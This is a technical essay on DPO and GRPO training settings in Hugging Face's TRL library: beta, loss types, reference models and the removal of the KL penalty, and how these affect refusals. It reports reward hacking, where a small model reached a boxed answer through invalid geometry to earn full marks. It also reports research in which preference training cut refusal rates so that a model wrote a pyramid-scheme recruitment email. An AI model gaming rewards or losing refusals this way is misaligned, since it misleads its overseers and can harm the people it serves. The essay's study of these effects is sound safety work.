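Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) addresses a weakness in the derivation. Bradley–Terry rewards describe people who sometimes disagree, but a typical dataset contains each pair only once, with one label. The data therefore imply that the preferred answer always wins, which would require an infinite difference in rewards, and the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin m grows. According to Hugging Face's summary, the IPO paper shows that near-certain preferences effectively weaken the KL constraint. IPO replaces the sigmoid loss with a squared error, (m − 1/(2β))², which gives each pair's margin a finite target.

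The meaning of that target depends on whether a library sums the log-ratios over an answer's tokens or averages them. A margin of 5 is small for a whole answer but enormous per token. The library's version can also matter. Argilla's tutorial series *RLHF and alternatives* warned readers that, because of a "discrepancy", they had to install TRL's development version to use IPO.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − β × m), is zero once the margin m reaches 1/β, so the pair then stops affecting the model. Of the losses in the table, this one and IPO most strictly limit how much drift a single pair can cause.

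Robust DPO deals with wrong labels, and its main setting is label smoothing, ε, the assumed probability that the two answers in a pair are the wrong way round. The loss is

((1 − ε) × L − ε × L_swapped) / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss and L_swapped is the same loss with the answers exchanged. With ε at 0.1, this is 1.125 × L − 0.125 × L_swapped. If one label in ten really is wrong, the errors cancel on average and leave the loss that clean labels would have given.

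TRL sets label smoothing to 0 by default, which assumes that every label is right, a strong assumption when the preferences come from GPT-4's scores. By Hugging Face's description, the setting affects only robust DPO and one rarer loss, so raising it under the default loss does nothing. With ε at 0, the formula above reduces to ordinary DPO, so a user who selects "robust" without raising label smoothing also changes nothing. The name "robust" can mislead too, because the correction protects against bad labels but not against drift, since the push on a pair with a consistent label never fades to zero.

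The default beta is a larger problem for the length-normalised loss. Hugging Face traces this loss to *SimPO* (2024), and *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, later used it with a reference model. Dividing by length makes the margin a difference between per-token averages, which are hundreds of times smaller than whole-answer sums. At a beta of 0.1, a pair counts as 90% settled only when the margin reaches 22 per token. If all of that came from the rejected answer, its average token would have to fall from near certainty to a probability of less than one in three billion. In practice, therefore, the push hardly weakens, and only the learning rate and the length of the run limit the drift. The index gives a beta of 2.5 for *SimPO*, which lowers the 90% point to about 0.9 per token. Its recipe for *Tülu 3* sets only the loss type, so anyone who copies it unchanged trains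 at a beta of 0.1.

Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. One paper in the index gives this term the same weight as the DPO loss, while another gives it a weight of 0.005. If the user lists both losses without specifying weights, TRL weights them equally, which makes the SFT weight two hundred times the second paper's value.

### Style, length and benchmark scores

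Most published evidence on DPO concerns how much people or other models like the answers. On the Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the output of a 6-billion-parameter model with summaries written by people. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries about 61% of the time when the model was trained with DPO, and 57% when it was trained with reinforcement learning at its best setting. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

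When GPT-4 judged summaries in the same experiment with a simple instruction, it favoured longer and more repetitive ones than people did. The researchers had to ask explicitly for conciseness to bring its verdicts closer to the human ones. UltraFeedback's preferences also come from GPT-4, so they may have a similar bias towards length.

The loss has a length effect of its own. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example from UltraFeedback, a pair of answers to a request for a crab bisque recipe. The preferred answer is 508 tokens long, while the rejected one has 16 tokens and amounts to a title with a confidence score. Reaching a margin of 22 through the preferred answer alone requires each of its tokens to become only about 4% more probable, whereas doing so through the rejected answer alone requires each token to become a quarter as probable.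 The long answer can therefore produce the same margin with much smaller changes per token, and it also contributes far more terms to the gradient.

According to Hugging Face's summary, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) concludes that standard DPO is inherently sensitive to length and often makes models verbose. It proposes giving less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends beyond the length of the shorter one, with one half as a good starting point. TRL supports this, but by default it gives the whole answer full weight.

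Verbosity is a real change in behaviour that users notice, but it can also raise scores from a judge biased towards long answers. The Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* observes that DPO on UltraFeedback keeps improving results on "vibey" tests such as AlpacaEval, in which a model judges which answer is better. On MT-Bench, which also uses a model as the judge, *Zephyr*'s runs differed by about as much as people often treat as noise. None of these tests measures whether a model declines harmful requests.

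In the original paper, Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline late in training on dialogue and asked whether the cause was over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls. They left the question open. One later remedy in Hugging Face's index is to mix the preference loss with a small SFT term.

### How training on refusals reduced refusals

The clearest evidence that the preference loss can affect safety comes from an experiment meant to increase refusals. Razin and colleagues took two small chat models that already declined most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over other answers. If both or neither were refusals, a small reward model chose the preferred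 answer. The researchers then ran DPO on 85% of the pairs.

Gemma's refusal rate on those training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the prompts held back for testing. Before training, Llama twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

The loss depends only on the margin, so it is the same whether the preferred answer gains 11 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 11, or the preferred one loses 48 and the rejected one loses 70. In the second case both answers have become far less likely, and their probability has to go to other answers, which the loss does not take into account. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability.

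They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. In the small model OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the average probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". An invented example with two coordinates per word shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate stand for disagreement and the second for emphasis:

- "No" is (1, 0).
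- "Never" is (1, 1).
- "Yes" is (−1, −1).

Training moves the model in the direction of the preferred word minus the rejected one, which is (0, −1) because the disagreement the two words share cancels out. Each word's score changes by the dot product of its coordinates and that direction, so the score for "Never" falls by 1, "No" stays the same and "Yes" rises by 1. Since probabilities must add up to one, "No" can lose probability to its opposite, "Yes", even though "No" was the preferred word.

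In over 70% of the refusal pairs, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. Most of what the two answers shared, including the refusal itself, cancelled out of the correction. Razin and colleagues scored this kind of similarity using the model's internal representations. On UltraFeedback, training on the highest-scoring pairs lowered the preferred answer's probability the most, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer.

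Refusal rates also fell under the IPO loss. Adding an SFT term prevented the fall, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Training on up to 15% of pairs also raised them more, but refusals fell again when the share was larger. Preference pairs that drew on answers from many different models caused no displacement.

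The SFT result supports the premise that settings change behaviour that matters. With the same model and data, adding one component to the loss prevented a large drop in refusals, and TRL leaves that component off by default. The filtered-data result counts against the premise, since the default loss was safe with better pairs. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of beta. A higher beta should limit the damage because training stops pushing each pair apart sooner, but it only restrains the margin between the two answers, so both can still become less likely together.

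It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Few hobbyists train on pairs of refusals. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there because the probability moves to answers about as good as the preferred one. People who try to make an already cautious model safer by training it on pairs of its own sampled answers are most at risk, since both answers will often be refusals.

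Later work has mostly added options rather than changed the default. *AlphaPO* (2025), according to Hugging Face's summary, reshapes the reward to give finer control over displacement and over-optimisation. TRL offers it only through an experimental trainer, so users of the ordinary DPO trainer will not find it unless they look for it. Hugging Face does acknowledge in its current manual that DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than preferred ones more likely.

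TRL also logs the average log-probability of the preferred answers, so a user can see displacement happen but can't tell from the log whether it is harmful. When Gemma was trained on filtered data, the log-probability of the preferred refusals fell about as much as in the failed run (46 compared with 59), yet the model refused more often than before.

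## Which model the training is anchored to

Beta sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model, but the behavior this penalty preserves depends on which model is the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* gives the exact solution behind DPO, in which the best model reproduces the reference model if all answers to a prompt earn the same reward. Training on preferences unrelated to refusals should therefore leave the refusal rate at the reference model's level, whether high or low.

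### The same data on a chat model and its base model

Suppose that a developer has released a base model and a safety-trained chat model built from it. Given a certain harmful request, the chat model declines 90% of the time and the base model 10%. (These numbers are invented, and a real base model might do neither, for example by continuing with more questions.) Two users run DPO with the same preference data, one on each model, and each keeps the starting model as the reference. This is how often the best possible model would decline:

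| What the data reward | Chat model, beta 0.1 | Chat model, beta 0.5 | Base model, beta 0.1 | Base model, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering and declining equally | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Answering, by 0.1 | 77% | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Declining, by 0.1 | 96% | 92% | 23% | 12% |

The higher beta helps preserve the chat model's refusals when the data favour answering, but it also makes it harder for the base model to learn to refuse. To bring the base model to a refusal rate of 90%, the data would have to favour declining by 0.44 at a beta of 0.1, and by 2.2 at a beta of 0.5. A high beta is therefore a cautious setting only if the reference model already tends to refuse.

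Real runs give weaker protection than the table suggests, because the loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset. When the dataset contains no harmful requests, the model keeps refusing them only if training changes the weights too little to affect that behavior.

### When the user names no reference

If the user doesn't specify a reference model, the default is, in Hugging Face's words, "the model state before DPO training starts". This is sensible because when someone fine-tunes a safety-trained chat model, training is anchored to that model even if they have never heard of reference models. The default also makes the choice of starting model more important, since that model supplies both the initial weights and the standard for measuring drift.

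The anchor moves whenever someone starts a new run from a published community model. Suppose six people fine-tune in turn, each starting from the previous person's model, and each run lowers the refusal rate by five percentage points, from 90% to 60% overall. Each run's KL divergence from its own reference is at most about 0.012, and the six divergences add up to about 0.046. The last model's divergence from the original chat model is 0.31, nearly seven times that sum. To measure this full divergence, the sixth person would have to name the original chat model as the reference, which requires one more argument and enough memory for a second model.

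### Switching an adapter off

At 16-bit precision, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB, and a separate reference model doubles that. LoRA users can avoid the second copy. The original weights stay frozen and a new adapter's correction starts at zero, so switching the adapter off restores the model from before the run. The trainer can therefore run each pair through the same weights twice, once with the adapter and once without. PyTorch's *disable_adapter*, the manual page for a torchtune function, describes this use for DPO. Axolotl's *feat: enable trl's autounwrap*, a code change, made this method the default for adapters, with an option to load a separate reference model instead.

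Some users leave out the explicit reference model to get around a technical problem. In the GitHub discussion *ref_model not needed in Fine_tune_a_Mistral_7b_model_with_DPO.ipynb*, one person reported that a suggested change to a training notebook had solved a memory problem. In the forum thread *Ref_model in DPOTrainer*, another user's notebook froze with an explicit reference model but ran without one, and the user asked whether leaving it out would affect anything. It shouldn't if the adapter is new and sits on a complete model, but it might if the adapter has already been trained.

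Many people first train an adapter with SFT and then want to run DPO on the result. They can merge the SFT adapter, which means adding its correction permanently to the original weights, or they can leave it separate. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* gives one reason to leave it separate: an adapter takes up a few megabytes, while a full model takes up several gigabytes. The choice can change the anchor:

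| Starting point for DPO | Reference model |
|---|---|
| Complete chat model with a new adapter | The chat model, with the new adapter off |
| SFT adapter merged, with a new adapter on top | The SFT model, with the new adapter off |
| SFT adapter left separate and trained further, with the adapter off for the reference | The original model, without the SFT |
| SFT adapter loaded twice, with one copy frozen | The SFT model |

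In the third case, the model already differs from its reference when training begins, so the log-ratio margins don't start at zero. Suppose SFT had raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 22 relative to the rejected one's. With a beta of 0.1, the loss would start with a 90% probability that the preferred answer wins, and the pair's gradient would get a fifth of the usual initial weight. If SFT had moved the pair 22 the other way, the weight would be almost twice the usual value. The run would still look normal, but it would weight the pairs differently.

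This mistake doesn't always make a model less safe. In the thread *Proper Adapter Loading for SFT and DPO*, a user had fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat and wanted to run DPO on the unmerged adapter. With the adapter off, the reference would be Meta's safety-trained model, arguably a better anchor for refusals than the user's fine-tuned version. If the SFT adapter had been trained on a base model, the anchor would be a model with little training in refusing. The reply discussed file sizes, the order of the adapters and quantisation, but not the reference model.

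Hugging Face's earlier manual offered three solutions to the problem: loading two full copies of the model, merging the adapter into the model first, or loading the adapter twice under different names. If the original model was stored at 4-bit precision, the manual advised users to convert the weights back to higher precision before merging. They then had to compress the merged model again or accept the extra memory use.

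The current manual no longer contains this guidance. Its general rule is that the reference is the model before DPO, and one of its examples continues training an existing adapter without naming a reference. For the rule to hold there, the trainer must keep a frozen copy of the starting adapter, because switching the adapter off would give the original model instead. TRL 0.29 removed the option for naming a separate reference adapter, according to the automatic summary of hjh0119's *bump trl to 0.29* (2026). That proposed change to the training library ms-swift would keep the option in ms-swift. The same script may therefore need changes for different libraries or versions.

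Users can check which model is the anchor by looking at the training log. TRL logs the implicit reward of each answer, which is beta times the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. If the reference is the starting model, these rewards begin at zero. The first log entry should then be close to zero but may not be exactly zero, because by default it averages the first ten training steps. A first entry far from zero suggests that the reference is some other model.

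### Storing or refreshing the reference

The trainer can also compute and store the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset before training begins. This doesn't change the anchor, but it frees the memory that the reference model would take up during training. With the default three epochs, it also means running the dataset through the reference model once instead of three times. The option is off by default and doesn't work with streamed datasets.

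Refreshing the reference during training, by contrast, changes the anchor. If the user turns this option on, TRL replaces the reference weights every 512 updates with a mixture of 60% of the current model's weights and 40% of the old reference's. After five refreshes, the original model's share of the mixture is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. On one graphics card with the default batch size and a dataset of 64,000 pairs, that happens about a third of the way through the first epoch. Each refresh also moves the reference towards the current model, which shrinks the margins, so pairs that had nearly stopped affecting the model start to change it again. A single run can therefore drift step by step, much like the chain of six users.

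Refreshing the reference model is off by default and doesn't work with adapters that have no separate reference model, so most LoRA users are unlikely to use it. The method's better harmlessness scores suggest that refreshing the reference model doesn't necessarily make the trained model less safe. The effect would depend on which kinds of responses are preferred in the training data.

### How strong an anchor, and which one

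Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested both the strength and the choice of the anchor. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback: a Mistral model that the *Zephyr* team had already put through SFT, and Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with its own on about 800 instructions. These are the scores, adjusted for answer length, with each starting model as its own reference:

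| Beta | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 (TRL's default) | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

The best beta was a fifth to a tenth of TRL's default of 0.1, but only slightly above values that did damage. Tulu 2 scored best at 0.02, but at 0.01 it fell below its starting score. This is a reasonable argument for the default, which scores one or two points below the best but is well above the harmful values.

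A strong anchor also limits how much the model's own preferences change. With the Mistral model at a beta of 0.1, the better answer had the higher implicit reward in 72% of held-out pairs, but the higher probability in only 49.5%. The accuracy that TRL logs is based on implicit rewards and measures improvement over the reference model, so a user who sees 72% may wrongly conclude that the better answer is now usually the more probable one.

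The anchor doesn't restrain every token equally. Liu and colleagues found that DPO changed a few tokens far more than the rest, especially at low betas. Among the common tokens, the marker that ends an answer lost the most probability, and answers grew longer. The KL constraint applies to whole answers, so it permits extreme changes to single tokens. This could matter for refusals, since an answer's first few words often determine whether it is a refusal, but the experiment tested only instruction following.

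Liu and colleagues then tried other models as the reference. The Mistral model reached 20.25 when they anchored it to Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which comes from the same base model and scores 20.55 itself. It reached only 15.37 when anchored to Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, which was lower than when it was anchored to its own starting point. Tulu 2 improved slightly, to 11.17, with Llama 3 as the reference, but got worse with the Mistral reference, and its output degenerated at betas of 0.1 or below. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be similar to the model in training. Results from two models are weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers had no tool for measuring similarity.

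A different reference can help because the loss rewards a larger gap between the two answers than the reference model already has. If the reference strongly favours the better answer, the model in training has to favour it even more strongly. The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to anchor a community model to the safety-trained chat model it came from, since the two are closely related. But Liu and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so their work doesn't show whether this anchoring preserves them.

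### Training without a reference

Some preference methods use no reference model. The simplest version drops the reference probabilities from the DPO loss, leaving only the difference between the model's own log-probabilities for the two answers. Liu and colleagues proved that this amounts to maximising the reward plus beta times the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible answers. In effect, the anchor is a model that writes at random, with every answer equally likely, and a higher beta pulls towards that model instead of the starting model.

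In a comparison on the Mistral model, DPO without the reference model scored 12.84 at its best beta, compared with 16.25 for standard DPO. Its answers were 3.6 times as long as before training, compared with 1.8 times for standard DPO. Its best beta was 100, ten thousand times standard DPO's best value, so a user who drops the reference model can't sensibly keep the old beta.

ORPO and CPO replace the anchor with an SFT term, while SimPO relies on length normalisation instead. In a comparable test, ORPO scored 14.7, above DPO at a beta of 0.1 but below DPO at its best beta. ORPO's advantage in earlier comparisons therefore came at least partly from users keeping DPO's beta at 0.1.

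The main practical attraction of these methods is that they need no memory for a second model. But LoRA users already avoid the second copy by switching the adapter off, and other users can compute the reference probabilities in advance. Training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model at full precision takes roughly 112 GB for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, so a 16-bit reference adds only about an eighth. Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows how to load the reference at 8-bit precision, which halves the extra memory. Methods without a reference still save computing time, because the trainer runs only one model.

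An SFT term anchors the model to the preferred answers in the dataset. If those answers include no refusals, nothing in the loss directly preserves refusing. Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented a fall in refusals, but their preferred answers were mostly refusals and their loss still had a reference model, so their result doesn't show whether the same would happen with ORPO or CPO. Liu and colleagues compared answer quality, length and token probabilities, but didn't test refusals or how much the models forgot from earlier training.

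TRL users who want ORPO have to choose a different trainer, which Hugging Face keeps in the experimental part of the library. The standard DPO trainer always has a reference model, and setting beta to zero would make its loss constant, so the model would learn nothing. In GRPO, setting beta to zero removes the reference model but training continues, and several of Hugging Face's recipes do this.

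## Reinforcement learning with the drift penalty switched off

TRL's GRPO trainer sets beta to zero by default, so it runs with no drift penalty and no reference model. The default was 0.04 as recently as April 2025. GRPO is popular for tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and later used it to train its reasoning model R1.

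### One update, step by step

In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for the method, the example trains a small Qwen chat model on a set of mathematics problems. Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, by default eight answers of up to 256 tokens each.
2. A reward function scores every answer. In the example, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
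3. If beta is above zero, the trainer estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at every token of every answer.
4. The trainer changes the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, minus beta times the estimated divergence.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct line of algebra in a wrong answer becomes less likely, along with the mistake that followed it.

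The older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains an extra model to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory that model would need. Because GRPO compares each answer only with the others for the same problem, every advantage is zero if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong.

By default, TRL processes eight answers per graphics card in each update and generates eight answers to each problem. With a single card, each update therefore depends on one problem.

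GRPO also limits change through clipping, which is easy to confuse with the drift penalty. Clipping stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved more than 20% from its value when the model wrote the answers. The formula compares the model with a recent version of itself, although Hugging Face describes clipping as keeping the model near the "reference policy". Clipping can limit each update, but many small updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change. By default it has no effect, because the trainer uses each batch of answers for only one update, and the two probabilities are still equal when that update is computed.

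### What the penalty costs

To estimate the divergence at a token, the trainer takes the reference model's probability for that token and divides it by the current model's. Calling this ratio x, the estimate is

x − ln x − 1

This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the model samples a token with probability 0.1 and the reference model gave it 0.9, then x is 9 and the estimate is 9 − 2.2 − 1, or about 5.8. Here are the penalties for that token and three others:

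| Probability now | Probability in the reference | Estimate | Penalty at beta 0.04 | Penalty at beta 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.80 | 0.23 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |

Advantages usually have a magnitude of around 1, so a penalty of 0.23 is noticeable and one of 0.004 is not. The last two rows show the example from the first section, in which a model's refusals fell from 90% to 60%. Their estimates average 0.31 when weighted by how often the model now produces each outcome, which matches the exact divergence calculated in that section. At a beta of 0.04, the penalty for that change in behaviour would be about 0.012.

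The estimate is right on average, but it produces a different pull towards the reference than the exact divergence would. *The critical implementation detail of KL loss in GRPO* argues that a penalty placed directly in the loss has to cover the whole vocabulary, not just the sampled tokens. If the only possible tokens are those in the first two rows of the table, the pull, measured on the score that decides between them, averages 0.8 times beta instead of 0.4 times beta. For the last two rows, it averages 0.30 times beta instead of 0.43 times beta. The penalty can therefore be stronger or weaker than its definition implies, and the same beta may have a different effect in a library that calculates the penalty differently.

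### From 0.04 to zero

The change began as a way to save memory. ingambe (2025), in *GRPO*, a code change for TRL, proposed not loading the reference model when beta is zero, because the model would go unused. The default beta was still 0.04, so the change would affect only people who had switched the penalty off themselves.

Quentin Gallouédec, the maintainer who contributed the GRPO trainer, asked for evidence that training without the penalty worked. ingambe ran TRL's then-current example for 15 minutes on eight GPUs and reported that the model converged. The example rewarded summaries for being close to 20 characters long. Any 20-character string earns the top score, even 20 copies of the letter "a", so the reward can rise without the summaries being any good. Gallouédec replied that he expected the reward to rise, and that the penalty was meant to keep the model near its starting point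 for "stability, safety, and generalization". He suggested reading the model's answers during a long run on a real task.

ingambe couldn't afford a long run, but did train a model with half a billion parameters on mathematics and posted one of its answers. The problem asked for a whole number that comes to 3. After several lines of invalid geometry, the model added ½ and 2, got 3, and put it in the box for the final answer. The reward function reads only the box, so this answer would have earned full marks.

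ingambe's main argument was that the penalty isn't the only brake. The trainer can also clip gradients, which means shrinking any correction above a set size. ingambe set that limit at 0.2 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, and thought this a good trade for the memory saved, especially with a default beta as low as 0.04. But TRL's default limit was and still is 1.0, so someone who now gets a beta of zero by default doesn't also get the tighter clipping that ingambe used with it. Gradient clipping also limits only single steps. Another maintainer, Edward Beeching, approved the change as useful when there is little training data and the model is unlikely to move far. It went into TRL on 18 February 2025.

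Ten days later, a user who had been training with beta set to zero reported exploding gradients, which a beta of 0.001 was enough to prevent. By April, the default was still 0.04, but the description of beta in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* included a warning that a value of zero "may be numerically unstable for long training runs".

Hugging Face's manual for version 0.22.1 gave the default as zero and dropped the warning. That version came out on 29 August 2025, according to the release list in von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026), so the default changed between April and that date. TRL's stability promise did not yet apply because the library had not reached version 1.0, but going back to 0.04 would now have to wait for version 2.0.

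Hugging Face says it switched the drift penalty off by default because several studies had shown that it is "not essential for training with GRPO" and leaving it out had become common practice. It cites *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *DAPO*. All three study reasoning and measure success by correct answers. They are good evidence that a model can learn mathematics without the penalty, and an unnecessary penalty wastes memory and time.

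Experiments that start from a base model are weaker evidence about a chat model's other behaviour, because a base model has little safety training to lose if it drifts. "R1-Zero-like" training starts from a base model, as does *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* describes as the first thorough replication of reinforcement learning on a base model. TRL's example starts from a chat model, but the library leaves the drift penalty off by default for both kinds of model.

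### What a default run no longer records

Without a reference model, a run needs less memory. LoRA runs don't need a second copy of the model anyway, but they save the time of running the model again on every answer.

TRL also logs the KL divergence only when beta isn't zero, so a default run neither penalizes drift nor measures it. Someone who wants to measure drift with almost no penalty could set beta to a negligible value, such as one in ten million, but would then have to run the reference model as well.

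The old default also gave users a second way to track drift, the logged loss, though few probably recognised it. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user worried that a run with a loss near zero wasn't learning anything. The reply multiplied the final KL divergence, about 0.00055, by the default beta of 0.04 and got 0.000022, almost exactly the reported loss. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so they cancel out of the logged loss, leaving only the drift penalty, even though they still change the model.

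Setting beta to zero removes that remainder. If every answer were the same length, the loss would be zero throughout. But answers usually differ in length, and the current default counts every token equally, so longer answers have more influence on the total. A negative loss mostly means that longer answers scored better than shorter ones.

### Other libraries and recipes

Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists the same defaults as TRL for beta (zero), loss averaging and reward scaling. According to the documentation, a beta of zero reduces memory use and speeds up training, while a higher value keeps the model closer to the reference model.

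veRL, a rival library built for reinforcement learning, doesn't use GRPO unless the user selects it. For the loss, veRL averages over tokens by default, much like TRL. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the manual page of a library whose settings have the same names as veRL's, gives the drift penalty as off by default but tells users to turn it on for GRPO. The default weight is then 0.001. Here the default and the recommendation point in opposite directions, so a user who selects GRPO and reads no further trains without the penalty.

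Teams that kept the penalty have mostly made it very small. Hugging Face's recipes for reproducing DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on volunteers' computers, both set beta to 0.001, a fortieth of TRL's old default. At this value, even the large shift in the first row of the table incurs a penalty of only 0.006. A beta this small may be enough to prevent numerical problems, as it was for the user with exploding gradients, but it hardly restrains what the model learns to do.

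The table shows how TRL's own defaults changed:

| Setting | April 2025 | By late August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.04 | 0 |
| Averaging of the loss | "bnpo": tokens on one processor | "dapo": tokens in the whole batch |
| Scaling of rewards | Within each group | Within each group |
| Sampling temperature | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Tokens the model can choose from | The 50 most likely | All |

The last two changes affect which answers the model tries. At a temperature of 1.0 and with no limit on the choice of token, it samples from its full range of answers, including rare ones that the older settings would have made rarer or impossible. This gives training more variety to select from. A rare kind of answer can also become common if it scores highly, and with beta at zero the loss doesn't penalise that shift.

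### Averaging and answer length

Hugging Face first implemented GRPO with its original averaging, in which each answer's loss is averaged over its own tokens. If two wrong answers have the same advantage but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, both answers count equally, so each token in the longer one receives a tenth as much correction as each token in the shorter one. When answers are right, each token in a short answer is reinforced more strongly than each token in a long one. This pushes the model towards short answers when it is right and long ones when it is wrong.

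The current default, "dapo", averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, so every token counts equally. The April 2025 default, "bnpo", computed this average separately on each processor. If a processor had room for only one answer at a time, "bnpo" became identical to the original method. Like the gradient-accumulation error, this was most likely to affect users whose processors had the least memory.

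The "dapo" option reduces length bias but doesn't completely remove it. Hugging Face says this in its explanation of the formulas, although it says in the list of settings on the same page that "dapo" is meant to eliminate the bias. Some bias remains because "dapo" divides by the number of tokens in the batch, so if answers double in length, each token's share of the correction halves. Another option, "dr_grpo", avoids this by dividing by a constant, usually the maximum answer length.

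That maximum length may affect how long the model's answers become more than the choice of average does. TRL's default of 256 tokens is less than 200 words, while the recipe for DeepSeek-R1 allows 32,768 tokens. An answer that is cut off before the final result normally scores zero, so a default run on hard mathematics problems would teach the model to reach a result quickly, whether or not it has worked the problem out. *DAPO*'s recipe excludes cut-off answers from the loss. TRL supports this but turns it off by default, and Unsloth advises against it because the KL estimate can be undefined when most answers in a batch are cut off.

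### Scaling and question difficulty

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. The next table is for groups of eight answers that score 1 or 0. The last two columns add up the sizes of all eight advantages and compare the total with that of an evenly split group:

| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Problem's weight, with scaling | Problem's weight, without scaling |
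|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 66% | 44% |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 87% | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 66% | 44% |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0% | 0% |

Scaling gives relatively more weight to problems that the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias and recommends no scaling. Hugging Face cites that paper in support of dropping the KL penalty and the original averaging, but keeps scaling on by default. One practical reason to keep it is that without scaling, the size of each update depends on the units of the reward. Scaling by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise that treats all problems in a batch alike. On one graphics card with default settings, this has the same effect as the default scaling because the batch contains only one problem.

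Scaling also enlarges small differences in reward, which may matter more for behaviour outside mathematics. Suppose a reward model scores four answers 0.50 and the other four 0.51. After scaling, the advantages are about −1 and 1, as large as those for wrong and right answers in the evenly split group above. If all eight answers are refusals, and the reward model slightly prefers the longer or warmer ones, the trainer reinforces that preference just as strongly, even though it may be noise.

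### Whether refusals survive

Whatever the value of beta, the drift penalty applies only to the prompts in the training data, as in DPO. If those are all mathematics problems, a model's refusal rate on a harmful request could fall from 90% to 60% while the logged divergence stayed near zero. The penalty may still protect refusals indirectly, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer and limiting changes to one kind limits how far the weights can move, but a run on mathematics hardly tests this protection.

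The penalty is also weak where it conflicts with the reward. Some checkable tasks, for example in computer security or chemistry, include prompts that resemble harmful requests. A refusal scores zero, and whenever another answer in the group succeeds, training makes the refusal less likely. In the formula for the optimal model, ignoring reward scaling, a difference of 1 in reward multiplies the odds of answering by e^(1/β), which is about 72 billion at the old default beta of 0.04. So even that default would mainly have protected behaviour that the reward neither encourages nor discourages.

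A user could therefore use the drift penalty deliberately, by mixing harmful requests into the training data and giving every answer to them the same score. The advantages would then all be zero, so only the drift penalty would affect training on those prompts, pulling the model back whenever its refusals began to change. At TRL's default beta, the same prompts would have no effect. A more direct method, which the trainer supports, is to add a second reward function that scores refusals, although the user then has to decide which requests the model should refuse.

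Safety training may often survive without any of this, for several reasons. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so each update changes how often it does things it already does. Supervised fine-tuning can instead train it to reproduce text it would almost never have written. TRL's default learning rate for GRPO is also as low as the one for DPO. In the forum thread about the zero loss, the divergence was tiny at the end of the run, although the penalty was on. Chat models also rarely refuse mathematics problems, so this kind of reward seldom affects refusals directly.

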